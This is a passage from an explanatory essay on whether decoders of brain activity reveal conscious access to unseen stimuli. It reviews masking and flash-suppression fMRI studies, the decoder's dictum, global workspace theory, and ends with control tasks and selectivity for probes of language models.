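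They measured category information by comparing patterns of brain activity rather than with an ordinary classifier. In a separate scan, they recorded the patterns that clearly visible faces and houses produced in each person's brain. They then checked whether the pattern for a hidden face was more similar to the pattern for visible faces than to the pattern for visible houses, and did the same for hidden houses. The table gives each region's Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if the region carries category information than if it does not. By convention, a value between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong. A value below 1 favours the absence of information.

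| Region | Volunteers denied seeing the picture but guessed above chance | Volunteers guessed at chance |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Object-selective cortex | about 7,200 | 31 |
| Posterior face and place areas | 155 | 8.3 |
| Anterior face and place areas | about 59,000 | 1.9 |

When the volunteers guessed at chance, the evidence was strong in object-selective cortex, an area at the side of the occipital lobe that responds more to objects than to scrambled pictures. It was moderate in V1 and the posterior areas, and too weak to rely on in the anterior areas, which respond to faces and places in a more abstract way. Stein and colleagues also searched the whole brain for category information about these pictures and found none that survived correction for the number of locations searched.

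Category information increased from the back of the visual areas to the front, both for pictures that the volunteers could see and for pictures that they denied seeing but could still guess better than chance. It stayed flat for pictures that they guessed only at chance, which Stein and colleagues take to mean that the brain had processed the shapes but not the categories. The odd value for V1 in the middle column is probably noise, since a direct comparison found no difference in V1 between the two kinds of hidden picture.

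The result shows that the volunteers' cortex carried information about the pictures even though their guesses, over thousands of trials, showed no sign of it. But a difference between two correlations is not on the same scale as d′, so the result is not direct evidence that the cortex distinguished the pictures better than the volunteers did.

### A conflicting map

In *No Evidence for Neural Overlap between Unconsciously Processed and Imagined Stimuli*, Dijkstra, van Gaal and colleagues (2021) showed 35 people pictures of a rooster, a fish, a football and a watering can for about 17 milliseconds each. On half of the trials a mask followed immediately and hid the picture. On the other half it followed 66 milliseconds later, which left the picture easy to see. The volunteers judged whether each picture showed something animate. Their sensitivity (d′) was 3.74 for the visible pictures and 0.05,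 close to chance, for the hidden ones.

A classifier could tell the hidden pictures apart from activity in a high-level visual area on the left side of the brain, in the temporal pole and in lateral frontal cortex. It failed in the early visual areas, where Haynes and Rees had decoded orientation and Stein and colleagues found category information.

Most visual signals pass through the early areas on their way to the later ones, so the early areas probably did contain information that the classifier failed to detect. The signal in this experiment was weak even when people saw the pictures. In the left visual area, the classifier was right 51.9% of the time for visible pictures and 51.2% for hidden ones. Dijkstra and colleagues attribute the low accuracy partly to the mask, because the slow blood signal mixes the response to the picture with the response to the mask.

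The low d′ is also weaker evidence of unawareness than it seems. The Bayes factor was too close to 1 to show whether the volunteers performed at chance or slightly above it. They judged only whether a picture was animate, whereas the classifier distinguished individual pictures, including the rooster from the fish and the football from the watering can. A volunteer might notice that two flashes differed in colour or shape without knowing which one showed an animal.

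### Many trials from a few people

Researchers can also look for weak signals by scanning a few people for a long time. Mei, Santana and Soto (2022) had seven volunteers each complete 1,728 trials over six days. On every trial, the volunteers saw one of 96 greyscale images between two bursts of visual noise, judged whether it was animate, and rated their experience as none, a brief glimpse or clear. A computer adjusted how long each image appeared so that volunteers would report no experience on many trials. The images they reported not seeing at all lasted 25 milliseconds on average.

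On those trials, four of the seven volunteers showed no ability to tell animate from inanimate images, while the other three guessed above chance. In the original analysis, the researchers decoded the category of the unseen images from visual, parietal and prefrontal areas in most of the volunteers.

Mei and Soto (2025), in *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision*, reanalysed these data with a more demanding test. They trained each classifier on one person's brain data and tested it on another's, for all 42 ordered pairs. This can work only if unseen images produce similar patterns in different people. The classifiers could decode the category from visual, parietal and prefrontal cortex. When Mei and Soto kept only the four people who guessed at chance, decoding still worked in visual and parietal areas, but not in prefrontal cortex.

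The effects were small. Mei and Soto measured performance by the probability that a classifier gives a random animate image a higher score than a random inanimate one, which is 0.5 at chance. The colour scale of their brain maps stops at 0.55, although some voxels may exceed it. A value of 0.55 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.18, less than in any of the regions where Fogelson and colleagues found information. The 42 pairs come from only seven brains, each appearing in 12 pairs, so they provide much less evidence than 42 independent pairs would. The result held under a different method in the 2025 analysis, but that analysis reused the 2022 scans, so it does not replicate the experiment.

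### Pictures that people deny seeing but can guess

The three volunteers who guessed above chance resemble blindsight patients, although their brains are intact. Stein and colleagues looked for the brain activity that accompanies successful guessing in similar cases. Their volunteers varied widely in how well they could identify faces and houses they had just called invisible. Those who did better tended to have more category information in object-selective cortex and in the anterior face and place areas, with a correlation of 0.38 in each after adjusting for the strength of the mask. There was no such relationship in V1.

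If this correlation is real, the information that supports a guess is in high-level visual areas, and information in V1 is not enough. But a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation between people. It also does not show whether the volunteers were unaware. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers who guessed well may only have had a stricter criterion, which the study could not measure because it never showed the masks without a picture.

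### Decoders trained on visible stimuli

A classifier trained on hidden stimuli can use any difference between two sets of brain patterns, including differences that the rest of the brain has never had to interpret. Training it on visible stimuli and testing it on hidden ones greatly restricts which differences it can use. People can report what they see, so something in the brain must be able to interpret the patterns that visible stimuli produce. If the classifier still works on hidden stimuli, they must produce some of the same patterns.

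Stein and colleagues' method includes this test, because they compared every hidden picture with patterns from visible ones. Fogelson and colleagues trained classifiers on visible drawings of faces and tools and could then identify hidden ones in five occipital and temporal regions, regardless of the hiding method. Classifiers trained on the hidden drawings could not identify the visible ones in any region, but the reason may simply be that weak signals make poor training data. Mei and Soto also found that classifiers trained on visible images could label unseen ones, even in a different person's brain and even when they kept only the four people who guessed at chance.

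Dijkstra and colleagues found no such transfer anywhere in the brain. They suggest that when someone sees a picture, signals from frontal areas back to visual cortex change the format of the pattern, and that masking prevents this. In support, they found the left visual area was less strongly coupled to prefrontal cortex when the picture was hidden. They also note that experimenters who reported transfer often hid their stimuli by giving the two eyes different inputs instead of masking them.

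The method of hiding the stimuli cannot be the whole explanation, since both Stein and colleagues and Mei and Soto used masks. Low statistical power is at least as plausible. Dijkstra and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since a classifier that barely works within one condition is unlikely to work across two.

When classifiers transfer between seen and unseen stimuli, an unfamiliar code is unlikely to be why people cannot use the information. The signal may instead be too weak or too brief, or it may not reach some other part of the brain. Haynes and Rees left open whether information about orientation has to pass a threshold of activity or reach another region before people become aware of it.

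### Words and sentences

Written language is a better test of whether the meaning of unseen stimuli can be decoded, because a word's shape usually has little to do with its meaning. In *Neural Correlates of Subliminal Language Processing*, Axelrod, Bar and colleagues (2014) used continuous flash suppression to hide text for ten seconds at a time. They analysed data from 15 native Russian speakers. Each block contained either four six-word sentences about neutral subjects such as the weather, or random strings of letters arranged in the same way. The words appeared one by one for 0.4 seconds each.

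After every block, the volunteers said whether it had contained sentences or nonwords, and then whether they had seen the text or guessed. The researchers had told them that spotting a single word would be enough to answer correctly. The researchers kept only the blocks on which the volunteers reported guessing, about 80% of the total. The volunteers were right on 51.7% of those blocks.

Axelrod and colleagues then examined 11 regions of the brain's language network, which they located in each person by showing visible sentences. After correcting for the number of regions, they found that their classifier could distinguish the hidden sentences from the nonwords in two regions. It was right 56.2% of the time in the left posterior superior temporal sulcus, a groove at the side of the brain, and 54.7% of the time in the left middle frontal gyrus. In the left inferior frontal gyrus, which includes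 Broca's area, a classic language area, it was right 49.1% of the time.

The classifier's 3-point lead over the volunteers in the frontal region could well be luck, and its 4.5-point lead in the temporal region is borderline significant, judging from the published standard errors and treating the two scores as independent. Accuracy in both regions stayed above chance when the researchers varied the number of voxels, which makes it less likely that the result depended on one arbitrary choice.

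Even a secure result would not have shown that the brain understood hidden sentences. Real words contain familiar letter combinations that random strings mostly lack, and sentences also have grammar. Axelrod and colleagues deliberately made the two kinds of text as different as possible to have the best chance of finding an effect, and they say that they cannot tell from this design which difference the classifier used.

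Sheikh, Carreiras and Soto (2019), in *Decoding the Meaning of Unconsciously Processed Words Using fMRI-based MVPA*, came closer to isolating meaning by using real words throughout. (MVPA, or multivoxel pattern analysis, is the kind of decoding described here.) They briefly showed volunteers masked words in Spanish and Basque, some of which named animals. The volunteers judged each word's category and rated its visibility. The researchers counted a word as unconsciously processed if the volunteers reported no visual experience and could not distinguish the categories.

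The researchers looked in seven regions that earlier research had linked to the meaning of words. They could decode the category of unconscious Spanish words in four of these regions: one in the parietal lobe, the posterior cingulate gyrus and two in the frontal lobe. For Basque words, they could decode it in two regions, part of the temporal lobe and also the posterior cingulate gyrus.

A classifier that detects the concept of an animal should work in both Spanish and Basque, since a horse is the same animal in either language. Sheikh and colleagues found no evidence that their classifiers transferred from one language to the other. They suggest that a representation shared between languages may require deeper, conscious access to meaning. The classifiers may instead have relied on features of particular words, such as common letter combinations. The lack of transfer does not prove this,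 because weak signals make transfer hard to detect, but it leaves the study without what would have been the best evidence that the classifiers decoded the meaning of unseen words.

### Objects that do not fit the scene

To recognize that an object is out of place, the brain must combine the object with its surroundings. Faivre, Dubois and colleagues (2019), in *Imaging object-scene relations processing in visible and invisible natural scenes*, tested whether it can do this for pictures that people do not see. Eighteen volunteers looked at photographs of a person using either a suitable object or an absurd one, for example a woman drinking from a cup or from a plant. Each photograph appeared three times for 33 milliseconds between masks. Longer gaps between the photograph and the masks made the photograph visible.

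When the volunteers could see the photographs, a classifier could distinguish suitable objects from absurd ones in 12 brain regions, including several in the frontal lobes, with 54% to 59% accuracy. When the photographs were hidden, it could not do so in any region.

The Bayes factor for the hidden photographs was inconclusive in every region, favouring neither the presence nor the absence of information. The classifier was only modestly successful with visible photographs, so it might easily have missed a weaker signal. Faivre and colleagues accordingly say that the null result may reflect the limits of their study. They also report that two attempts to reproduce earlier behavioural signs of unconscious integration have failed, which makes such integration less likely.

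The volunteers had some awareness of the hidden photographs. They reported a vague glimpse on some trials, and in tests after the scan they could tell upright photographs from inverted ones 56% of the time. But they could not tell whether an object suited its scene (51.6% accuracy), which was the feature the classifier was meant to decode.

### The frontal lobes

Several of these studies found information about unseen stimuli in frontal cortex, which some theories consider central to access. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of information when a network that includes frontal and parietal areas broadcasts it to many other parts of the brain. If all information that reached frontal cortex were broadcast this way, decoding a stimulus there would show that the person had access to it.

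Mei and Soto argue that their results count against the theory because the category of unseen images was decodable in frontal and parietal areas. But the classifier found nothing significant in the prefrontal cortex of the four people who guessed at chance, whose data matter most to the argument. Mei and Soto point out that restricting the analysis to four people leaves only 12 pairs, which makes any effect harder to detect. In a second analysis, they compared how similar the images were to one another in each brain region with how similar they were in ResNet50, an image-recognition network. The two were correlated in frontal regions for the same four people, but the scale on their maps only goes up to a correlation of 0.04.

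Axelrod and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion from their result in the middle frontal gyrus. The result conflicts with the original form of the theory, according to which unconscious stimuli would not activate the frontal lobes at all. It fits a later version, in which conscious access requires activity across large parts of the frontal lobes rather than in one spot.

The other frontal findings do not converge on one location. Fogelson and colleagues found information in the precentral sulcus, but only with one method of hiding the stimulus. Sheikh and colleagues found frontal information for Spanish words but not Basque ones, and Stein and colleagues found none for pictures when performance was at chance. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that information can reach frontal cortex without becoming accessible. If it can, a decoder's success there would not be enough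 to infer access.

### Which findings are secure

| Study | Content | Sample | Test of unawareness | Result for unseen stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and Rees | Tilt of a grating | 4 | Forced choice: 50.3% | About 57% in V1; nothing reliable in V2 or V3 |
| Fogelson and colleagues | Face or tool | 17 | Forced choice: 49.7% and 49.4% | Occipital areas with flash suppression; occipital, temporal and frontal areas with flicker fusion |
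| Stein and colleagues | Face or house | 43 | Forced choice: d′ of 0.02 | Strong evidence in object-selective cortex, moderate in V1, weak in the anterior face and place areas |
| Dijkstra and colleagues | Which of four pictures | 35 | Judgement of animacy: d′ of 0.05 | 51–52% in high-level visual, temporal and frontal areas; nothing in early visual areas |
| Mei and Soto | Animate or inanimate | 7, of whom 4 guessed at chance | Report of no experience, plus forced choice | Visual and parietal areas in the 4 people at chance |
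| Axelrod and colleagues | Sentences or nonwords | 15 | Report of guessing, plus forced choice: 51.7% | 56.2% in one temporal region; 54.7% in one frontal region |
| Sheikh and colleagues | Animal or other word | Readers of Spanish and Basque | Report of no experience, plus chance-level judgement | Different regions for each language; no transfer between them |
| Faivre and colleagues | Suitable or absurd object | 18 | Forced choice in a later test: 51.6% | Nothing found; the data are inconclusive |

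The best-supported finding is that visual cortex can carry a small amount of information about pictures whose category people cannot guess. Three research groups found this using different pictures, ways of hiding them and methods of analysis. It is less certain that the information is about category itself, because faces, houses, tools and animals also differ in shape.

The orientation finding is plausible but less secure on its own, because it comes from four people. The evidence that a decoder can read the meaning of unseen words is weaker still. One of the two language studies did not try to separate meaning from spelling and grammar, and the decoders in the other failed to transfer between languages. The location of the information in the brain is also unsettled, because the maps change with the stimulus, the method of hiding it and the sensitivity of the analysis.

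One clear counterexample is enough to refute Premise 3, and the best candidate is the experiment with faces and houses by Stein and colleagues. The volunteers judged the same feature that the researchers decoded, on the same trials, and as a group they performed at chance. If they had any access to the category, it was too slight for 43 people, with 200 attempts each, to guess measurably better than chance. A defender of the premise could reply that the evidence for chance performance is only moderate, and that the test may have missed a little access. But access that slight falls far short of being ready to report the category and reason from it.

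## Information a decoder can read and information the brain uses

The information that Stein and colleagues found in visual cortex may have been too weak to affect a guess, or it may have been in a form that an experimenter could decode from a scan but the rest of the brain could not read. To distinguish these possibilities, we need evidence about what the rest of the brain does with a decoded pattern.

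### From decoding to representation

Neuroscientists often treat successful decoding as strong evidence of what a brain area represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this assumption the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. A state could meet this definition without being available to reasoning or report, so representation requires less than access consciousness does. If decoding cannot establish that a state is a representation, it also cannot establish that the state is access conscious.

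They reconstruct the reasoning behind the dictum as follows:

1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from patterns of brain activity, the patterns contain information about the conditions.
2. If a group of nerve cells encodes something, there must be some way to decode it, or it would not be a code.
3. A representation is a state that carries information about its usual causes, in a format that the rest of the system can use.
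4. Linear classifiers are similar enough to the brain's own way of decoding to stand in for it.
5. Therefore, if a linear classifier can decode information from a pattern, this is good evidence that the pattern represents the information.

Ritchie and colleagues mainly object to step 4. Ivanova and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they treat a linear classifier as roughly approximating what the next stage of a system could pick up. Some neuroscientists go further and call information "explicit" if a linear classifier can read it, because a single cell receiving the pattern could do the same.

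Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers are "informationally greedy". The classifiers use any difference that separates the conditions, and their training doesn't favour the differences the brain uses.

### A difference that no cell reads

For example, suppose two cells in visual cortex respond to a grating. When the grating tilts left, cell A's response averages 1 and cell B's averages 0. When it tilts right, the averages are reversed. The two responses vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1.

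A classifier would learn to subtract B's response from A's. The difference averages 1 for one tilt and −1 for the other, and its noise has a standard deviation of √2. This gives a d′ of 2/√2, or 1.41, and an accuracy of

Φ(1.41 / 2) = 76%.

If the only cell that receives signals from both A and B adds them, its input averages 1 whichever way the grating tilts, so its response does not distinguish the tilts. Adding is just as simple as subtracting, and both are linear. The classifier's success shows that a cell with the right connections could read the tilt, but the brain may not have such a cell.

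The brain could also use some of the information but miss most of what the classifier finds. If the receiving cell gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0.8, its input averages 1 for one tilt and 0.8 for the other, with a noise of about 1.28. That could support an accuracy of 53%.

Functional MRI makes the problem worse, because no nerve cell receives a voxel's oxygen level as input. The small voxel biases that Tong and Pratte attribute to irregular columns may have other causes. One suggestion is that V1 responds slightly more to lines that point towards the centre of gaze, which would produce a coarse map of preferences across the whole area. Another is that the classifier detects activity caused by the grating's edges. Recordings from individual cells show that V1 represents orientation, but a classifier may succeed there by using a different signal.

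The same uncertainty affects classifiers trained on visible stimuli and tested on hidden ones. If a hidden grating produced the same coarse bias as a visible one, a classifier could transfer perfectly even if no brain area could read that bias.

### Can better decoding save the inference?

Ritchie and colleagues quote several prominent researchers who seem to believe the dictum, anticipating the reply that no careful scientist does. The inference is still in use. *Canonical template tracking*, for example, presents above-chance decoding as informative about the content of brain representations. But many decoding studies do not need the dictum. In one, researchers showed objects at the edge of the visual field and decoded their shape from the part of V1 that handles the centre. They concluded that later areas had sent signals back to V1, which is a claim about processing.

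Part of the disagreement is about what "representation" means. Robinson, Quek and Carlson (2023), in *Visual Representations*, use the word broadly, for any neural pattern associated with a given state, but note that others require the pattern to be relevant to behaviour. Under the broad definition, almost any decodable pattern is a representation, so we can't infer from the label that the brain can use it.

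The dictum can fail even if it is applied only to the areas where decoding works best, because a ranking of areas by decoding accuracy can be nearly the opposite of a ranking by specialisation. For example, most cells in V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet functional MRI decodes motion better from V1. In one experiment that Ritchie and colleagues cite, accuracy was 86% in V1 and 65% in V5/MT+. A small bias in how the early visual areas respond to different directions seems to explain the higher accuracy in V1.

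Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) take the milder view that decoding gives a partial picture of the information in a brain area and its format. But they point out that a decoder meant as a model of the brain's own computation should work forwards, towards the activity that controls movement, rather than backwards to a stimulus label such as "left". This is because the brain has to produce suitable behaviour, which suggests checking decoded patterns against what people do.

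### Patterns that predict behaviour

In 2007, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher compared brain patterns from trials where people categorised a shape correctly with patterns from trials where they made a mistake. According to Ritchie and colleagues, a pattern analysis could recover the shape's category from early visual areas whether or not the answer was correct, but from object-selective cortex only when it was correct. Information in the early areas was therefore not enough for a correct answer.

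*Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* adds that the effect was in one part of object-selective cortex, and that the categories looked very different from one another. The result agrees with the link Stein and colleagues found between successful guessing and information in object-selective cortex. But they also found information there when people guessed at chance, so that information may be necessary for a correct guess but does not seem to be sufficient.

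Early brain activity can also be related to whether a trial is correct, at least for simple features. In *Fast Feature- and Category-Related Parafoveal Previewing Support Free Visual Exploration*, decoding of a picture's colour differed between correct and incorrect trials within the first 150 milliseconds.

Even a pattern of brain activity that predicts behaviour may not guide it. A later brain area may have to transform the information before the brain can use it to guide behaviour, and the untransformed pattern would still correlate with the person's answer. Ritchie and colleagues therefore prefer tests based on a psychological model of how people decide.

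One such model is signal detection theory. A linear classifier has the same structure as the observer in that theory, with its category boundary as the criterion. People tend to decide faster when the evidence is farther from their criterion. If the brain uses something like the decoded pattern, people should therefore respond faster when that pattern is farther from the classifier's boundary. Carlson, Ritchie and their colleagues found this relationship when people categorised objects, both with functional MRI and with MEG, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces.

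Robinson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a classifier could tell animate from inanimate objects along the whole ventral stream, the chain of visual areas involved in recognising objects. Distance from the classifier's boundary was related to reaction time only in the higher areas, so this test distinguished areas that decoding alone could not. There was no sign that the decision depended on the format of the information in the lower areas.

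This is stronger evidence of use than decoding accuracy alone, but it's still a correlation. An unusually clear picture of a dog could produce both a distinctive pattern in one brain area and a fast response, even if the response depended on a different area. Ritchie and colleagues say that such results are suggestive but don't settle what an area represents.

Decodable information can also fail to affect behaviour when people see the stimulus clearly. Robinson and colleagues describe an experiment by Moshel and colleagues in which a classifier used EEG, a recording of electrical activity from the scalp, to distinguish photographs of real faces from realistic computer-generated ones after about 170 milliseconds. The volunteers could not tell which faces were real. The classifier may have detected subtle differences between the images rather than anything like "fake", but the volunteers could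 not use even those differences in their judgements. Premise 3 therefore faces a problem even without masks, because a person can see a face and lack access to some of the information it produces in the brain.

### Unseen information that guides a guess

Some information about unseen stimuli does affect behaviour. In *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts*, Salti, Monto and colleagues (2015) briefly showed volunteers a short line at one of eight places around the centre of the screen, followed by a mask. The volunteers pointed out the line's location, guessing if necessary, and then said whether they had seen it. They were to answer "unseen" only if they had no perception at all of where it was.

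On unseen trials they chose the right place 50.7% of the time, compared with a chance level of 12.5%. Suppose that on a proportion p of these trials they had enough information to answer correctly, and that on the rest they guessed blindly. Then

p + (1 − p)/8 = 0.507,

so p is about 0.44. Under this simple model, they used information about the line on 44% of the trials on which they denied seeing it, and only about one correct answer in seven was luck.

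Salti and colleagues recorded EEG and MEG and trained a classifier to assign a probability to each location. From 271 to 800 milliseconds after the line appeared, the classifier gave the true location an average probability of 15.5% when volunteers had not seen the line but guessed correctly. When they guessed wrongly, the average was 14.3%, reliably above the chance level of 12.5%. The brain apparently retained some information about the location even when the person chose another one. Some of these errors may have been near misses, in which case the volunteers would have used some of the information.

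An unseen stimulus can also affect behaviour through priming. In a common experiment, volunteers decide as quickly as possible whether a visible number is greater or less than five. A hidden number flashes just before it, and they tend to respond faster if both numbers are on the same side of five. Because the experimenter chooses the hidden number at random, a reliable difference in speed shows that the hidden number caused it. In that respect, priming is better evidence that the brain uses the information than a correlation between decoding and behaviour is. But priming does not show which pattern in the brain carried the information, and the earlier caution about proving that the number was unseen still applies.

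### Holding unseen information in memory

Guessing and priming usually happen within a second or two. Pedale, Fontan and colleagues (2022), in *Nonconscious information can be identified as task-relevant but not prioritized*, tested whether people can keep unseen information for longer and use it according to an instruction. At the start of each trial, the 32 volunteers saw the shape that would be their target, either a circle or a diamond. The target and the other shape, the distractor, then appeared in different quarters of the screen, hidden by continuous flash suppression. After 5 to 15 seconds a pointer appeared, and the volunteers said whether it pointed to where the target had been.

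On trials where the volunteers reported no experience of the shapes, they said "yes" 7.3 percentage points more often when the pointer marked the target's location than when it marked the distractor's. With equal numbers of both kinds of trial, this small but statistically reliable effect corresponds to 53.7% correct answers. The volunteers also reported seeing something on about 10% of trials with no shapes, so they were not especially reluctant to report an experience.

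A second experiment hid the instruction too. The difference fell to 2.3 points, which was not reliably above zero. Volunteers still said "yes" more often to either shape's place than on trials with no shapes, so they seem to have retained both places without knowing which one mattered. Pedale and colleagues conclude that the instruction has to be visible, but the comparison between the experiments is less conclusive. The published averages and standard deviations give a difference of 5 points between the experiments, with a standard error of 3.2, which could easily be due to chance.

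In the third experiment, 30 volunteers did a similar task in a scanner, and their answers about unseen shapes were no better than chance. During the delay, a classifier could still distinguish trials with a hidden target from trials with no shapes, with 55.1% accuracy. It could also distinguish whether the final pointer indicated the target's or the distractor's place (52.8%). It could not identify which side of the screen the target had been on, although it did so 65% of the time when volunteers saw the shapes.

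Most of this decoding therefore concerned whether a shape had appeared, whereas the task required its location. The pointer result is closer to what the volunteers needed, but the effect was small and unrelated to how well they performed. The scanner experiment shows at most that the brain can keep information about an unseen stimulus for several seconds. The evidence that people can use this information comes from the first experiment.

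### Which of Block's conditions this use fails

Priming does not make content poised for use in reasoning, rational action or speech, so it meets none of Block's conditions. A hidden number can speed up a response the person is already preparing, but it does so whether or not this serves their purposes, and they cannot say what the number was.

A correct guess comes closer to being a case where the brain uses the information, because the person takes the right action based on it. But this happens only when an experimenter demands an answer and supplies the options. Like Block's ordinary blindsight patient, the person must notice and trust their own guess before they can reason from the line's location.

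The memory experiment is the hardest case to dismiss. The target changed from trial to trial, so retaining the two places was not enough. The volunteers' answers had to depend on the current instruction, which is part of rational control of action. Pedale and colleagues mention the simpler possibility that the visible circle automatically made the brain more responsive to a matching shape. Even on the more generous interpretation, the volunteers needed a pointer and a yes-or-no question, and they did only slightly better than chance. This might count as poor access under Block's looser notion, but the information was not freely available for reasoning or speech.

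### What changes when people see the stimulus

To find how brain activity differs between seen and unseen stimuli, Salti and colleagues compared only trials on which volunteers answered correctly. People usually perform much better with stimuli they see, so a difference in brain activity could otherwise reflect better performance rather than seeing.

The classifier decoded the line's location equally well on seen and unseen trials for about the first 270 milliseconds. After that, it gave the true location a probability of 16.2% on seen trials and 15.5% on unseen ones. The difference is small and comes from only 12 people. It remained statistically significant after a correction for lucky guesses, but only in a one-sided test.

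They also trained a simpler classifier to tell left from right. When they trained it on unseen trials, it worked as well on seen trials as on unseen ones. But when they trained it on seen trials, its average output for the correct side was 57.5% on new seen trials and only 54.7% on unseen ones. They infer that seen trials contained the information present on unseen trials plus something more. They traced the extra information to the upper parts of the parietal and frontal lobes, but acknowledge that it might be a stronger version of the same code rather than a new one.

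The information also changed over time in different ways on seen and unseen trials. A classifier trained at one moment works at another only if the pattern has stayed similar. On seen trials, each pattern lasted for about 160 milliseconds before another replaced it, as though the information passed through a series of stages. On unseen trials, the pattern was weaker but remained recognisable for longer. Salti and colleagues suggest that the information stayed in one state and slowly faded.

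The volunteers took an average of 701 milliseconds to answer correctly when they had seen the line and 878 when they had not. Some of the late difference could therefore come from making the decision or planning the response. But the classifier could not predict which location the volunteers would choose on trials with no line, so it was not just decoding finger movements.

In 2010, Aaron Schurger and colleagues also reported that patterns of brain activity were more reproducible from one presentation to the next when people saw a picture than when the same content was invisible. A lower signal-to-noise ratio did not adequately explain the difference. Reproducibility would matter to any brain area that reads a pattern through fixed connections, because a receiving cell has to respond to the one pattern that arrives, whereas a classifier can learn what a variable set of patterns has in common.

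### Global workspace theory and a rival

Dehaene and colleagues' version of global workspace theory offers an explanation of these results. The brain contains many specialised systems, such as those that analyse shapes or prepare movements, which work in parallel and without awareness. It also has a workspace, a network of widely connected cells in frontal, parietal and other areas, which can hold only a little information at a time. If activity evoked by a stimulus passes a threshold, the network amplifies and sustains it, making the information available to the specialised systems. People can then name, remember or reason about the stimulus.

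The theory predicts that seen and unseen stimuli should produce similar brain activity at first and diverge later, when only information about the seen stimuli enters the network. It also predicts more information in frontal and parietal areas on seen trials, and a series of stages as different systems use the information the network supplies. Salti and colleagues found all of this, although the effects were small. The theory is also consistent with the brain using information without conscious access, since a specialised system can influence a guess or a button press without the workspace.

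The workspace comes close to being a mechanism for Block's access consciousness, especially under his revised definition, which requires a representation to be broadcast for free use. Whether it also explains experience is more controversial. According to recurrent processing theory, experience depends on loops in which later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. On this theory, frontal activity reflects what people do with an experience they already have, such as categorising it, remembering it or deciding how to respond.

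The two theories need not conflict over access. Information could produce an experience through loops in visual cortex and still need wider distribution before a person could report or reason from it. Salti and colleagues' volunteers reported the line on every trial, so we cannot use their results to separate the activity that comes with seeing from that which comes with reporting.

### Seeing without reporting

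In *Decoding perceptual awareness across the brain with a no-report fMRI masking paradigm*, Hatamimajoumerd, Ratan Murty and colleagues (2022) tried to make that separation. They showed volunteers drawings of animals and objects for 33 milliseconds each, between masks. A drawing was visible when 200-millisecond gaps separated it from the masks, and almost impossible to see without them. In some runs, the volunteers reported whether each drawing was an animal or an object. In others, they ignored the drawings and counted occasional green discs.

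When the volunteers reported the drawings, visible ones activated the frontal lobes much more than masked ones. When they counted discs, this difference disappeared, although visible drawings still activated visual and parietal areas. The volunteers had evidently seen the visible drawings, because they recognised 88% of them in a surprise memory test. They claimed to recognise 7.5% of the masked drawings and 1.7% of new ones.

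A classifier could still distinguish visible from masked trials using frontal lobe activity when volunteers had nothing to report. Some voxels responded more to visible drawings and others less, so the differences cancelled out in the average. But the classifier did worse than when volunteers reported the drawings, and the frontal pattern that separated visible from masked trials in one task did not reliably separate them in the other. The patterns in visual and parietal areas transferred well between tasks.

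Both theories can explain these results. A workspace theorist can say that average activation was too crude a measure and that the patterns show the frontal lobes' involvement. A recurrent processing theorist can reply that counting discs is dull, so volunteers may have thought about the drawings anyway, but only about those they saw. Hatamimajoumerd and colleagues consider both replies reasonable. The masks were also timed differently in the visible and masked trials. If the patterns carry any trace of that timing, it could help a classifier separate the trials for reasons unrelated to seeing.

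Whether a drawing was visible or masked is a fact about the whole trial, whereas access concerns a particular content, such as the fact that the drawing showed an animal. When participants gave no report, the classifier distinguished animals from objects more than 80% of the time in the visual and parietal areas, but only 58% of the time in the frontal lobes, which was not significantly above chance. If the workspace always broadcast what people saw, we might expect stronger information about the category in the frontal lobes.

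The volunteers who counted discs could presumably have named a visible drawing if asked, so its content was available for report even though they were not reporting it. The loss of frontal activation therefore probably reflects a change in what they were doing with the content, not a loss of access. For the same reason, strong frontal activity during a report is a poor test of access. It may show that a person is using information, but not what else they are ready to use.

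### When a decoder finds nothing

The frontal lobes may have held the information despite the weak result for animals and objects. Dubois and colleagues (2015), whose work Ritchie and colleagues discuss, compared functional MRI with recordings from individual nerve cells in patches of macaque cortex that respond to faces. Both methods revealed which way a face was turned. In the patches nearest the front of the brain, individual cells also carried strong information about whose face it was, but the functional MRI decoder could not detect it.

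The arrangement of cells could produce such a failure. Suppose that a voxel contains 100,000 cells and that each responds more strongly, by one unit, to either face A or face B. If cells with different preferences are mixed at random, their preferences nearly cancel out. The sum of the differences will typically be about √100,000, or 316 units, so the average difference per cell is only

316 / 100,000 = 0.003 units.

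Every cell distinguishes the faces, but the voxel containing them hardly does. Cells that prefer the same direction of gaze or the same tilt are easier to detect when they are clustered, because their preferences then add up. A decoder's success can therefore depend as much on the cells' locations as on what they encode.

This is another reason not to treat failures to decode unseen stimuli from V2, V3 or prefrontal cortex as evidence that no information arrived there. Decoding may fail in an area only because the relevant cells are mixed together, so showing that a person lacks access to a stimulus requires evidence from what the person can do.

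## Information a probe can read and information a language model uses

A researcher who probes a language model can record every activation separately, so information isn't obscured the way it can be when a voxel combines signals from many cells. But a probe's success is as easy to overinterpret as successful decoding from a brain scan. The probe may have learned the task from its training examples instead of finding the answer in the model, or it may have found information that no later part of the network uses.

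### When the probe learns the task

A probe for parts of speech can memorise that "walk" is a verb without detecting anything about grammar, because the activations for "walk" usually identify the word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives this example. Cross-validation does not catch this memorisation, because the same common words appear in the test sentences.

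John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check, the control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs, and trains a second probe of the same design on these labels. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising them. The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity:

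selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a linear probe labels 92% of words correctly on the real task and 70% on the control task, while a small neural network probe scores 95% and 90%. The neural network is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 22 for the linear probe. It memorises so well that its extra 3 points of accuracy on the real task are weak evidence about the language model.

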